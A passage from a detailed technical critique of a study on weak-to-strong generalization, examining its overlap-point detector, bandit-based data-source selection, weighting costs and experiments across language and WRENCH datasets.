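The researchers attribute the harm to overweighted easy features. In the example with 70 overlap and 30 easy-only points, all 100 labels strengthen the weights on the easy pattern, but only 70 strengthen the weights on the hard one. When the student classifies a hard-only point, the easy half of the input is noise, and heavier weights on it add more noise to the prediction. The harm should grow gradually as the error rate rises, so 0.3 is better read as the level at which it became obvious in this set-up than as a general limit.

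The simulated errors were probably milder than real ones in one respect. The researchers set the number of wrong points directly, without running Algorithm 2 to choose them. Algorithm 2 would wrongly select the easy-only points that most resemble the hard-only group, and the hard-only points on which the weak model is most confident. In language data, the labels on those hard-only points may well follow a pattern, which is harder for a student to average out than random noise.

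The calculation with 300 hard-only points gave a detection error rate of 37% under fairly generous assumptions, a rate at which either kind of wrong point does noticeable harm. Real activations could separate the groups much better than that Gaussian model. Shin and colleagues could have measured Algorithm 2's error rate on their artificial data, where they know which patterns each point contains, but they report only how the student performs at error rates they chose.

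## Weighting overlap points and choosing data sources

Once Algorithm 2 has produced a list of likely overlap points, researchers can train the student on those points alone, give them more weight than the rest, or collect new data from sources where they are common. To test the mechanism, Shin and colleagues draw training sets of a fixed size in which the share of detected overlap points ranges from 0% to 100%. They also propose Algorithm 1 for choosing between sources of new data. They don't propose a weighted loss, in which errors on overlap points count for more during training, but a simple calculation shows how much data is given up when weighting is used to raise the density.

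### The cost of a higher density

Give every overlap point the weight w and every other point the weight 1. If overlap points make up a share p of the dataset, they carry wp of the total weight, which is wp + (1 − p). To raise their share of the weight to a target α, set

wp / (wp + 1 − p) = α

and solve for w:

w = α(1 − p) / (p(1 − α))

In the dataset of 300 overlap points and 700 others, the overlap share p is 0.3. Raising that share to 0.9 requires giving each overlap point 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.1) = 21 times the weight of each other point. Sampling with replacement produces the same weighting by repeating points. In 1,000 draws that are 90% overlap points, each overlap point is drawn 3 times on average and each other point 1/7 times, again a ratio of 21.

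Uneven weights make any average over the data noisier, because a few points dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) defines as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. If all points are equally noisy, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of that many points. In the example, the effective sample size is 7,000² / (300 × 21² + 700) = 368, so 1,000 points now count for about as much as 368. In general, n points shrink to

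n / (α²/p + (1 − α)²/(1 − p))

The table compares this with the cruder method of keeping all 300 overlap points and discarding other points until the target density is reached.

| Target density α | Weight w | Effective sample size | Points left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 840 | 600 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 568 | 429 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 368 | 333 |
| 1.0 | no finite weight | 300 | 300 |

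At moderate targets, weighting preserves much more of the data than discarding does. At 0.9 the two methods differ little, because the other 700 points have almost no effect on the result.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size most where overlap points are scarce. Shin and colleagues' detector found 77% overlap points in Amazon Polarity, so reaching an overlap density of 0.9 requires a weight of only 2.7, and 5,000 reviews have an effective sample size of about 4,560. In PAWS, where the detector found 13%, the same target requires a weight of 59, and 5,000 sentence pairs have an effective sample size of about 820.

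Weighting leaves the number of overlap points at 300, which the effective sample size doesn't show. If that number limits how well the student learns the hard pattern, as Shin and colleagues claim, a weight of 21 doesn't raise the limit, because it makes the doorstop joke count more without adding a new joke. Weighting can help only by reducing the harm from the other points, for example when the weak model's labels on hard-only points are systematically wrong.

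Long training can also reduce the effect of the weights, because a point's influence on the student shrinks with the gap between the label and the predicted probability. Once the student predicts an overlap point's label with 97.6% confidence, the gap is 0.024. With a weight of 21, the point's influence is then 21 × 0.024, or about 0.5, which is about the same as that of an unweighted point on which the student is undecided.

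Giving detected overlap points more weight also gives more weight to points the detector misidentified. In the earlier calculation with noisy confidences, the detector returned 254 real overlap points and 150 hard-only ones out of 1,000. The measured density is therefore 0.404, and for a target of 0.9 the formula gives each detected point a weight of about 13. This raises the real overlap density from 30% to only 57%, and it also raises the share of hard-only points from 30% to 36%.

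Collecting new data avoids the limit on distinct overlap points. If any number of points can be collected, one can collect more from a poor source and filter them. The choice of source matters under a fixed budget like the one Shin and colleagues assume. Such a budget could arise when the weak supervisor is a person who has to read every point.

### Sources as slot machines

A researcher who doesn't know which source has the highest share of overlap points must use part of a limited budget to find out. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler chooses among several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull earns money and gives information about that machine's payout. Playing only the machine that looks best so far risks missing a better one, but testing the others for too long wastes money. In Algorithm 1, the machines are K data sources,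 a pull is a batch of n points, and the payout is the share of the batch that the detector classifies as overlap points.

Shin and colleagues use the upper confidence bound method, which they credit to a 2002 paper by Auer. It scores each source by the highest density it could plausibly have, so a source can earn another draw either because its batches looked rich or because it has supplied few of them. The steps are:

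1. Draw one batch from every source, label it with the weak model, and run Algorithm 2 on it.
2. Give each source s the score (detected overlap points from s) / (all points drawn from s) + √(2 ln T / N_s). T is the total number of rounds, and N_s is the number of rounds so far that drew from s.
3. Draw the next batch from the source with the highest score. Label it, run the detector on it, and update the counts.
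4. After T rounds, return everything drawn, with a list of the detected overlap points.

The student then trains on all the data drawn, including the points that the detector didn't select. (The detailed version, Algorithm A1, counts the initial batches among the T rounds, whereas the short version in the main text adds them on top. The calculations below follow A1.)

Suppose there are 25 rounds and two sources, a rich one with a density of 0.9 and a poor one with a density of 0.1. Suppose also that every batch has exactly its source's density. Since √(2 ln 25) ≈ 2.54, the added term is 2.54/√N_s. The table shows the scores after the initial draws, before each return to the poor source, and at the end.

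| After round | Draws from rich source | Draws from poor source | Rich source's score | Poor source's score | Next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.437 | 2.637 | Rich |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.365 | 2.637 | Poor |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 1.859 | 1.894 | Poor |
| 18 | 15 | 3 | 1.555 | 1.565 | Poor |
| 25 | 21 | 4 | 1.454 | 1.369 | – |

The algorithm draws from the poor source 4 times and from the rich one 21 times. The final density is (21 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 25 = 0.772, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Drawing once from each source and then 23 more times from the rich one would give 0.868.

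The added term is so large that it caused three unnecessary draws from the poor source here, out of four. A density can't exceed 1, yet after one draw the term allows for an error of 2.54, because the formula treats a whole batch as a single observation. With 73 points per batch, as in the Amazon Polarity experiment, counting points instead of rounds would reduce the term after one draw to 0.30, and the poor source would never get a second draw. But this would be safe only if the detector's mistakes were independent from point to point. If one badly placed threshold misclassifies half a batch, the batch behaves more like a single observation.

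Badly placed thresholds are a realistic worry because Algorithm A1, as printed, runs the detector on each batch separately, and the detector sets its thresholds relative to the other points in the batch. Suppose the weak model's confidences are evenly spread between 0.5 and 0.7 on one source and between 0.8 and 1 on another. If each batch comes from a single source, the best thresholds are 0.6 and 0.9, so half of each source ends up in the hard-only group. If the batches were pooled, the best threshold would fall between 0.7 and 0.8, which would put all of the first source and none of the second in that group. Small batches add to the problem. For QuaRTz, one of the language datasets, a batch had only about 12 points, so a single point moved the measured density by 8 percentage points.

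### What the regret bound covers

Regret is the difference between what the algorithm achieved and what it could have achieved by always choosing the best source. Write o* for the density of the richest source and ō_t for the density of all the data drawn up to round t. Theorem 4.3 states that the expected regret per round satisfies

E[o* − ō_t] ≤ O(√(K log T / t))

The O means "up to a constant factor". As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches zero, so the density of the collected data approaches that of the best source.

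The proof gives an explicit constant of 2, apart from a negligible extra term. With two sources and 25 rounds, the bound on regret is 2 × √(2 × 3.22 / 25) = 1.01, while the regret in the example was 0.9 − 0.772 = 0.128. The two densities in the example differ by 0.8, so even an algorithm that always chose the poor source would satisfy the bound. One step of the proof also omits a factor of √2, and restoring it raises the bound to 1.44.

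The bound doesn't guarantee a better result than an even split between these two sources until about 280 rounds, or about 650 with the corrected constant. At 73 points a round, 280 rounds would use more than 20,000 points, four times as many as Shin and colleagues had for any of their language datasets. The theorem establishes that the algorithm eventually settles on the best source, but it has no bearing on experiments as short as theirs, for which the worked example is a better guide.

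A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns detected overlap. The proof assumes that the share of detected points in a batch is, on average, the source's true overlap density. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the real overlap points in every source. In source A, half of the points are overlap points and the detector wrongly selects 10% of the others, so the measured density is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. In source B, only 30% are overlap points, but the weak model is confidently wrong about many of the rest and the detector selects 40% of them, so the measured density is 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52. With more rounds, the algorithm becomes more certain to settle on source B. Its regret, computed from measured density, will go to zero, although source B's true density is 20 percentage points lower than source A's.

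The detector's errors would not change the ranking of sources if it made the same kinds of error at the same rates in every source and was more likely to select a real overlap point than another point. There is no particular reason to expect the same pattern of errors across sources that differ in topic or style.

### Five artificial sources

Shin and colleagues also tested the algorithm on their artificial data, where they could set the true overlap densities. They created five sources with overlap densities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.8, and split the remaining points equally between easy-only and hard-only. The algorithm drew 100 points in each of 50 rounds. The researchers compared the algorithm with drawing from random sources and with an oracle that always drew from the best source.

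The algorithm chose the best source increasingly often over the rounds, and its student became more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen sources. By the same calculation as before, with exact readings, the algorithm would draw from the best source in 27 of the 50 rounds. Its 5,000 points would include about 2,455 overlap points, compared with 1,300 for random choice and 4,000 for the oracle. So even when the best source is far better than the rest, 50 rounds close slightly less than half of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

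This setup doesn't isolate overlap as the cause of the better accuracy. The best source contains 10% hard-only points, while the worst contains 47.5%. If half the labels on hard-only points are wrong, mislabeled hard-only points make up 5% of the best source and about 24% of the worst. A student trained on the best source therefore gets both more examples of the hard pattern and cleaner labels. Selecting the source with the most accurate pseudolabels would lead to the same choice.

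### Real data, constructed sources

For the tests with language models, Shin and colleagues used 19 datasets and the same pair of Qwen and Llama models as in their other experiments. Because these datasets don't come divided into sources with many and few overlap points, the researchers ran Algorithm 2 on each dataset and used the results to build two sources, one with 90% detected overlap points and one with 10%. They then ran Algorithm 1 for 25 rounds and compared the student with one trained on data from randomly chosen sources, averaging over 20 random seeds.

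They highlight two datasets, Amazon Polarity and DREAM (reading questions about dialogues), on which the algorithm led to a better student. Shin's blog post cites these two as evidence that the method "consistently identifies data sources with higher overlap density". The conference slides likewise present the algorithm as increasing overlap and the extra overlap as improving the student. The appendix plots the results for all 19 datasets but gives no average gain, count of wins or significance test.

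The paper is more cautious than the slides. Shin and colleagues write that they don't always expect results like those for the two highlighted datasets, and that the method will fail if there are very few overlap points or if detection is very noisy. These caveats are reasonable, but they make failures hard to interpret. When the algorithm doesn't help, the mechanism may be wrong for that dataset or the detector may have missed the overlap points, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

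The larger problem is that the researchers used the same detector to construct the sources and to choose between them. If Algorithm 2 actually picked out long reviews, the rich source would be 90% long reviews, and Algorithm 1 would correctly choose it because its detector finds long reviews. Identifying the "richer" source is therefore little evidence that the detector finds overlap. Only the student's accuracy is independent evidence, since the researchers measured it against true labels.

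A gain in accuracy could still have more than one cause. The detector's hard-only points are those on which the weak model has low confidence. In DREAM, an average of 75% of the points outside the overlap group were hard-only. If the researchers filled the two sources randomly from these non-overlap points, the weak model had low confidence on about 67% of the poor source and about 7% of the rich one. For Amazon Polarity, the shares are 32% and 4%. A much simpler rule, which draws from the source where the weak model is more often confident, would pick the same source in both cases and need only the first half of the detector.

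A fairer test would compare two sources with the same share of hard-only points. Both might have 20% hard-only points, with 70% overlap and 10% easy-only points in the first source, and 10% overlap and 70% easy-only points in the second. The weak model would be about equally confident on both sources, so if the first produced a better student, that would be much stronger evidence that overlap helps.

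Sources with densities of 0.9 and 0.1 are also unusually easy to choose between. If the densities were 0.4 and 0.3 and were measured exactly, 25 rounds would give 14 draws from the richer source and 11 from the poorer one. The final density would be 0.356, compared with 0.35 for an even split. Realistic measurement errors could easily erase that difference. These experiments can't show whether real sources differ by 10 points or by 80, because the researchers set the densities themselves.

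A dataset can also have too few overlap points. In PAWS the detector found only about 660. At 51 points a round, drawing 21 times from a source with an overlap density of 0.9 would require about 960. The experiment must have reused points, run out of them, or followed a different schedule.

Both constructed sources also come from the same dataset, so they share a task, a style and a test set. Product reviews from a shop and complaints from a forum would differ in all three. A student trained on the complaints might perform worse on the shop's reviews than one trained on the reviews, even if the complaints had more overlap points, because their language is different. Algorithm 1 has no term for how relevant a source is to the student's target task.

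### Later selection methods

Shin and colleagues' method appears to be the only one published in 2025 or 2026 that selects or weights training examples by overlap. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a course project from February 2025, reimplements their detector and source selection. It also suggests limiting a strong model's capabilities by controlling the overlap in its data, because Theorem 4.1 bounds the strong model's performance. But the theorem sets an upper limit on the strong model's error, not a lower one, so it doesn't show that withholding overlap points would limit the model's capabilities.

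*Trust Functions*, the closest later work on choosing examples, selects those whose pseudolabels are likely to be right. It trains a small network to predict this from the weak model's last-layer activations, using a labelled dataset for a related task. It then applies the network to the unlabelled data and keeps the highest-scoring examples. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model labelled multiple-choice questions for a 13-billion-parameter student. The student scored 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% on the selected ones and 81.2% on true labels. Across eight combinations of models, results with the selected weak labels were statistically indistinguishable from those with true labels in five and significantly better in one.

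This filter could reject a sarcastic review that the weak model confidently mislabels, which Algorithm 2 would pass on. But it would keep "I want a refund" as readily as "I want a refund. It makes a great doorstop", since both labels are correct. The filter's strong results show that a researcher can gain a lot without looking for overlap, though the overlap points among the selected examples may still have produced much of that gain. One could check by training one student on the trusted examples with high overlap scores and another on an equal number with low scores.

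Other methods choose which model's labels to use. The selective method of Lang and colleagues skips the weak label when a classifier predicts that the strong model can already answer the question correctly. They trained the classifier on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and found that it worked to some degree on other subjects and harder questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak models and learns how much weight to give each. Training begins with the examples on which all the weak models agree, because those labels are more likely to be right. In the overlap account, these examples probably contain an easy pattern, but they may or may not contain a hard one.

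*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) also weights supervisors, and argues that the best supervisor depends on the student that will learn from it. Similarly, a source's overlap density depends on what the weak model can use, so replacing the weak model changes the density of every source and possibly how the sources rank. A researcher who switches to a better supervisor would have to estimate the densities again.

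Shin and colleagues' slides list synthetic data for weak-to-strong training among their next steps. Creating overlap points would remove the need to find a source rich in them. For example, someone could add "I want a refund" to the product review "It makes a great doorstop." They would have to know already that the joke is negative, which is the label the weak model can't supply. Adding "I love it" instead would produce a confidently mislabelled example. Starting from easy-only reviews avoids this problem because their labels are reliable, but someone then has to write a hard pattern that matches the label. A strong model could perhaps do that if it already understands sarcasm well enough to write it on request.

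## Tests across language tasks, labelling benchmarks and models

Most of the evidence on real data comes from one experiment, in which Shin and colleagues varied the share of detected overlap points in the student's training set and measured the student's accuracy against true labels. They ran it on 28 datasets. On 19 language datasets, Qwen1.5 0.5B labelled the examples and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B learned from those labels. The tasks include judging the sentiment of reviews and tweets, answering questions about a text, spotting ungrammatical sentences and predicting which chatbot replies people preferred. On nine WRENCH datasets, a four-layer network learned from the Snorkel label model's pseudolabels. (The appendix names a tenth WRENCH dataset, Mushroom, but the tables and plots leave it out.)

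For the largest language datasets, the weak model had 5,000 examples with true labels and the student had another 5,000 with pseudolabels. For the smallest, QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, each model had 833.

### One size, different densities

The researchers ran Algorithm 2 on each dataset to separate the overlap points from the rest. They then drew training sets of one fixed size, with overlap densities from 0% to 100%, and trained a student on each. The smaller of the two groups limits the size, because the 0% and 100% sets must each come entirely from one group. The sizes in the appendix fit this rule closely.

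In HellaSwag, for example, the 1,545 overlap points were the smaller group, so each training set had 1,545 points. If the researchers drew at random within each group, the sets looked roughly like this:

| Overlap density | Overlap | Easy-only | Hard-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 223 | 1,322 |
| 50% | 773 | 111 | 661 |
| 100% | 1,545 | 0 | 0 |

In the synthetic experiment, a higher overlap density also meant a larger training set. Here the size is fixed, so any gain has to come from which points the student sees. The design still can't separate the effect of the share of overlap points from the effect of their number, because at a fixed size the two rise together.

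### Low, medium and high regimes

Shin and colleagues report that the student's accuracy generally rises with overlap density. For the WRENCH datasets, they write that the student overtakes the label model in "many tasks" as density increases. They present the results as curves and don't give an average gain, a correlation or a count of the datasets where accuracy rose, so it is hard to judge how general the trend is.

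They sort the outcomes into three regimes:

- In the low overlap regime, there are too few overlap points or detection is too noisy, and the student does worse than the weak model.
- In the medium regime, the student does about as well as the weak model or slightly better.
- In the high regime, there are enough overlap points and detection is accurate, and the student approaches the strong ceiling.

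For each regime, the main figure shows one language dataset and one from WRENCH. The table lists these six and PAWS, which has the lowest detected density of all 28 datasets. CDR is about links between chemicals and diseases in medical texts, and Commercial is about recognising adverts in video frames. All sizes are averages over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Examples | Detected overlap points | Overlap density | Size of each training set | Regime |
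|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 5,000 | 3,850 | 77% | 1,150 | High |
| DREAM | 2,541 | 1,504 | 59% | 1,037 | Medium |
| QuaRTz | 833 | 347 | 42% | 347 | Low |
| PAWS | 5,000 | 663 | 13% | 663 | Not an example |
| Commercial | 32,065 | 23,077 | 72% | 8,988 | High |
| IMDb | 10,000 | 4,485 | 45% | 2,469 | Medium |
| CDR | 4,215 | 1,108 | 26% | 1,108 | Low |

(The IMDb training sets are smaller than either group's average size because the split varied so much from run to run, and the smaller group set the limit each time.)

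Within each setting, the regimes are ordered by detected density, as the mechanism predicts (42%, 59% and 77% for the language examples; 26%, 45% and 72% for WRENCH). But the training sets also get larger in the same order. The QuaRTz student had only 347 examples to train a probe with about 4,000 weights, and would probably have performed poorly whatever those examples contained. Repeating the Amazon Polarity and DREAM runs with 347 examples each would show how much of the difference between regimes is due to training set size.

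The definitions are also too flexible. The researchers assign a regime after seeing how well the student did, and they count noisy detection as low overlap. If a dataset has a high detected density but the student trained on it does poorly, one can always say that the detector was wrong. A stricter test would be to predict each dataset's regime from its detected density before training any students, then count the correct predictions.

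Shin and colleagues write on their conference poster, "The extent of overlap is predictive of W2S [weak-to-strong] generalization!" The experiment mostly tests the narrower claim that changing the overlap density within one dataset changes the student's accuracy. More overlap could help on every dataset even if datasets with more overlap don't show larger gains.

Results from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* allow a rough check across datasets. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-14B on labels from two weak models, using three of the datasets that Shin and colleagues used. The table lists the performance gap recovered (PGR) by ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels and the overlap density that Shin and colleagues' detector found.

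| Dataset | Detected overlap density | PGR with GPT-2 as weak model | PGR with Qwen-1.8B as weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 4% | 18% |
| CosmosQA | 48% | 21% | 21% |

The three densities are nearly the same, but PGR on SciQ is at least twice as high as on the other two datasets. Overlap depends on the weak model, and neither of these weak models was used to estimate the densities, so the true densities here could differ more than those in the table. Still, if detected density were a strong predictor of PGR, the PGRs should be closer together. Shin and colleagues could check this much better with the data they have, by comparing density with PGR across all 19 language datasets.

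Some of those datasets would add little, because the strong model had barely any advantage to recover. The plot for Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, runs only from about 50% to 52%, including the strong ceiling, so even a probe trained on true labels did hardly better than chance. On PIQA and ANLI, the ceiling was below 60%. A student can "approach the ceiling" on such datasets without learning much. The Anthropic HH result is particularly unfortunate because preference data are closest to the reward modelling that makes weak supervision a practical concern.

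### Overlap points alone against the whole dataset

The appendix plots also include a student trained on every pseudolabelled example, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to filter a dataset they already have.

The controlled students are at a large disadvantage against a student trained on the whole dataset, because they never train on more than half of the data. On Amazon Polarity, they train on less than a quarter. At 100% density there, the controlled student trains on 1,150 overlap points, while the whole-dataset student trains on all 3,850, plus 1,150 other points. If the whole-dataset student performs better, it may be because it had more overlap points.

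The comparison is more informative on datasets where overlap points are the minority. In HellaSwag, the student at 100% density trains on all 1,545 overlap points, and the student with the whole dataset trains on those plus 3,456 others, so any difference between them shows whether the other points help or hurt. According to the sizes in the appendix, overlap points are the minority in 11 of the language datasets and in CDR and SMS in WRENCH. The overlap account implies that easy-only points should make little difference and that hard-only points should do harm if their labels are bad enough. The differences can be read from the curves for all 13 datasets, but Shin and colleagues don't report or discuss them.

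In the source-selection experiment, the researchers trained some students on all the data drawn from the chosen sources and others on only the overlap points detected in that data. On Amazon Polarity, the first group scored about 91% and the second about 92%, judging from the plots, so discarding the remaining points helped slightly even though it left less data. This is encouraging for using the detector as a filter, but the filter may have worked for a reason other than overlap.

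### Cleaner labels as another explanation

Algorithm 2 puts an example in the hard-only group when the weak model has low confidence in it, and low-confidence labels are wrong more often. When the researchers raise the overlap density, they also remove the points with the worst labels. A student trained on cleaner labels usually does better, whether or not its examples contain two patterns, so the rise in accuracy could come from either the cleaner labels or the higher overlap density.

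How much cleaner the labels get depends on which points the overlap points replace. As an invented example, suppose the weak model mislabels 5% of overlap and easy-only points and 40% of hard-only points. At 100% density, 5% of the labels in every training set are wrong. The table shows the error rate at 0% density and the share of hard-only points among the non-overlap points. The last column gives the share of confidently labelled points rejected by the detector's second cut, which separates overlap from easy-only points.

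| Dataset | Hard-only share of non-overlap points | Wrong labels at 0% density | Confident points rejected by the second cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | 94% | 38% | 15% |
| IMDb | 89% | 36% | 12% |
| HellaSwag | 86% | 35% | 24% |
| DREAM | 75% | 31% | 15% |
| PAWS | 58% | 25% | 73% |
| Amazon Polarity | 35% | 17% | 16% |
| Tennis | 10% | 9% | 20% |

At these rates, moving from 0% to 100% density on IMDb removes six sevenths of the wrong labels, which alone could produce a steep curve. On Tennis, the share of wrong labels hardly changes, so a rise in accuracy there would be better evidence that overlap itself has an effect. But the size of the Tennis groups varied enormously between runs, so the average composition may describe few of them.

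The last column is more troubling. On all nine WRENCH datasets, the second cut rejects only 8% to 20% of the confidently labelled points, and the rest are classed as overlap points. Training on detected overlap points is therefore almost the same on these datasets as training on all the confidently labelled points, which a researcher could do without any theory of overlap. The second cut rejects a larger share on some language datasets, with the largest, nearly three quarters, on PAWS.

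Cleaner labels probably matter most where the weak model is poor, since Burns and colleagues' confidence filter stopped helping once the labels were 70% to 80% accurate. If this is also true of Shin and colleagues' models, Amazon Polarity is their most persuasive language example. The weak model is more than 82% accurate there, and the overlap points mostly replace easy-only points, so label quality probably explains less of any gain. But the strong ceiling is below 95%, which leaves little room for improvement.

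CDR is mild evidence that cleaner labels aren't always enough. Almost all of its non-overlap points are hard-only, so a high overlap density should clean up its labels more than on nearly any other dataset. Yet CDR is the example of the low regime, where the student does worse than the label model. The evidence is only mild because it assumes that the label model's confidence on CDR tracks its accuracy, which the results don't confirm.

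Shin and colleagues had true labels for these datasets, so they could easily have reported the weak model's error rate in each of the three detected groups. This would have tested their assumption that ε1 is much smaller than ε2, which they make without measuring either rate on real data. It would also have provided real rates to use in place of the invented ones above.

### The control that is missing

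The synthetic experiments only partly address the objection about labels. Training on cleanly labelled easy-only points didn't help with hard-only points, but the design of the data made that result nearly inevitable. In a pretrained language model, the activations for "I want a refund" and for a sarcastic joke may both point in a general "unhappy customer" direction. Correct labels on plain refund requests could then be enough to teach the student to handle sarcasm.

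The experiment on real data needs to compare overlap points with easy-only points at equal label accuracy. In SciQ, the detector found 831 easy-only points and 2,240 overlap points. Suppose the weak model is right about 90% of the easy-only points and 95% of the overlap points, so the easy-only group has 748 correct labels and 83 wrong ones. Dropping 44 of the wrong ones at random leaves 787 points with 95% accuracy. The researcher would then draw 787 overlap points with the same accuracy, train one student on each set, and compare the students. The true labels are used only to test the explanation, so a practitioner wouldn't need them.

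If overlap points help a student learn hard patterns, the student trained on them should outperform the other, mainly on test examples where the weak model is unsure. If the original gains came from cleaner labels, the two students should do about equally well. Matching the weak model's average confidence as well as its accuracy would control the comparison better, because confident examples may be more typical of their class and easier to learn from.

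This is feasible, since the appendix shows that ten of the 19 language datasets have at least 660 points in each group. Of these, ANLI would be less useful because its low ceiling leaves little difference to detect. SciQ, MultiRC (reading questions that draw on several sentences) and SST-2 (film review sentences) look more promising. Most of the WRENCH datasets are unsuitable because the detector found too few easy-only points in them, with only 54 in YouTube.

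For the real datasets, the researchers report only overall accuracy. They could run the detector on the test set and split the accuracy of the students they already trained by kind of point, as in the synthetic experiments, to see whether those students improved where the overlap mechanism predicts. Cleaner labels could also explain gains on difficult examples, but a gain confined to easy-only test points would be strong evidence against the overlap account.

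### Decision trees as the student

All the main experiments used neural networks as students, so the trend might depend on how neural networks learn. Shin and colleagues tested this on the WRENCH datasets by replacing the four-layer network with XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They ran the overlap detector on the raw inputs instead of a network's activations. The results were noisier, but accuracy still rose with overlap density.

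In a second test, the researchers kept XGBoost as the student but used a four-layer network to help find the overlap points. They trained the network on the pseudolabels, and the detector then compared examples by the network's activations. They report a trend similar to the main experiment's and conclude that overlap is a hidden property of the data, so points detected with one model are useful for another.

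The XGBoost result does address one concern. In the main WRENCH experiment, the detector used the activations of a network like the student, so it might have picked examples that suited that kind of network, such as ones it could fit easily. XGBoost doesn't use those activations, so it wouldn't benefit from such a bias to the same degree.

The conclusion about a hidden property goes further than the evidence. Both tests used the same label model, and the first cut depends only on that model's confidence. The second cut rejects so few points in WRENCH that the choice of representation can't change the selection much. On IMDb, for example, the second cut keeps 88% of the confident points. If two detectors shared the first cut and then each kept a random 88% of the remaining points, on average 88% of the points one selected would also be in the other's selection, even though neither had looked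 for a hard pattern. We would therefore expect a different detector to show a similar trend even if the second cut were meaningless.

If removing low-confidence labels helps a neural network by making its training labels cleaner, it will probably help decision trees too, because they can also fit wrong labels. So the XGBoost tests don't help decide between the two explanations, but they do make it less likely that the trend is specific to one architecture.

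Changing the weak model would be a harder test, because overlap depends on what the weak model can use as well as on the data. One could detect overlap points with one weak model, then train a student on the same examples with another weak model's labels. If the proposed mechanism is right, the benefit should persist when the two weak models have the same blind spots and shrink when they don't. The researchers ran their transfer tests only on WRENCH, but they could also test transfer between language models, for instance by using Llama 3 8B's activations to choose training examples for a student from another family.

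### From one task to another

Shin and colleagues didn't test whether a detector built for one task works on another, which is a separate question from whether overlap points transfer between models. They ran Algorithm 2 afresh on each dataset, with new thresholds and a weak model or set of rules made for that task. The SciQ and HellaSwag tests therefore share a procedure, but nothing the detector learned. The thresholds would probably transfer badly, since the first cut puts 37% of SciQ but 59% of HellaSwag in the hard-only group.

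For language models, every new task needs some true labels to train the weak model before anyone can look for overlap points. The research is motivated by the case where the weak supervisor is a person, who would not need this training but would have to say how sure they are about each label. People's stated confidence might separate the examples better or worse than a small model's.

The selective method of Lang and colleagues depends much more on transfer between tasks. It uses a classifier to decide when to skip the weak label. To train the classifier, they have the strong model answer ARC questions, mark each answer as right or wrong using the true labels, and teach the classifier to predict the result from the question. On the target task, the student trains on the strong model's own answer if the classifier gives that answer at least an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise the student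 trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples. The method is useful only if the classifier trained on ARC also works on tasks without true labels.

Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing gives 50%. They compared the ARC classifier with classifiers trained on each target task. The last column shows how much of the advantage over guessing remained after the transfer.

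| Target task | Trained on the same task | Trained on ARC | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 92.1% | 89.3% | 93% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 85.1% | 79.0% | 83% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 88.0% | 79.9% | 79% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.4% | 63.6% | 58% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 69.3% | 47.7% | None |

The classifier transferred well to SciQ, which also consists of science questions, and progressively worse to tasks less like ARC. On GSM8K it was slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues list maths among the areas to which the classifier generalises, although their own results show otherwise. This failure matters because they intend the method for new tasks that are harder than the labelled ones.

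As a control, Lang and colleagues trained a version of the student to predict which examples it can get right, but didn't use the predictions to choose labels. The table gives test accuracy with Qwen-1.8B as the weak model.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.10% | 80.85% | 81.37% |
| Weak labels, plus learning to predict what it knows | 89.98% | 82.56% | 82.27% |
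| Full selective method | 90.60% | 83.39% | 83.85% |

On SciQ, the version without selection achieved 1.88 points of the full method's 2.50-point gain, or 75%. It achieved 67% of the gain on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Much of the improvement therefore came from the extra training on ARC, and less of it came from choosing between labels than the headline results suggest. The results for overlap density don't include a comparable version without selection, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from selection.

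The gains are modest. On BoolQ, the full method beat the best alternative training objective by only 0.06 points with this weak model, and Lang and colleagues don't give error margins. Changing the classifier's training set made little difference on SciQ, where accuracy was 90.6% with ARC, 90.7% with CosmosQA and 89.8% with Winogrande. This suggests that the student can benefit even from a classifier trained on a rather different task, as long as the target task is not too far from the classifier's training data.

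### Fine-tuning, other models and longer answers

The linear probes probably kept the strong model well below its real ability. In Shin and colleagues' plot for BoolQ, the strong ceiling is below 75%, whereas Lang and colleagues got 89.9% on the same dataset by fine-tuning Qwen-14B on true labels. The models differ in size and family, so probing may not explain the whole difference, but the result is consistent with the gap Burns and colleagues found between probing and fine-tuning.

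Whether the student is a probe or a fine-tuned model affects what "hard pattern" means in the experiments, because an example with no hard pattern that a probe can use may have one for a fine-tuned student. Fine-tuning could also change how much selection matters. Selection would matter less if a fine-tuned student learned the hard patterns from fewer examples, or more if its greater freedom made it easier to copy the weak model's mistakes.

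The study is fairly easy to repeat because the researchers have released their code. *The Overlap Paradigm* adds a separate toolkit with example notebooks, but it presents the original curves and no new results. The first cut needs only the weak model's confidence, but for language models the second compares last-layer activations, so someone must have access to them and run a suitable model on every example. The post is therefore only partly right that overlap analysis remains practical for very large models because it looks at the dataset and not at the model's internals.

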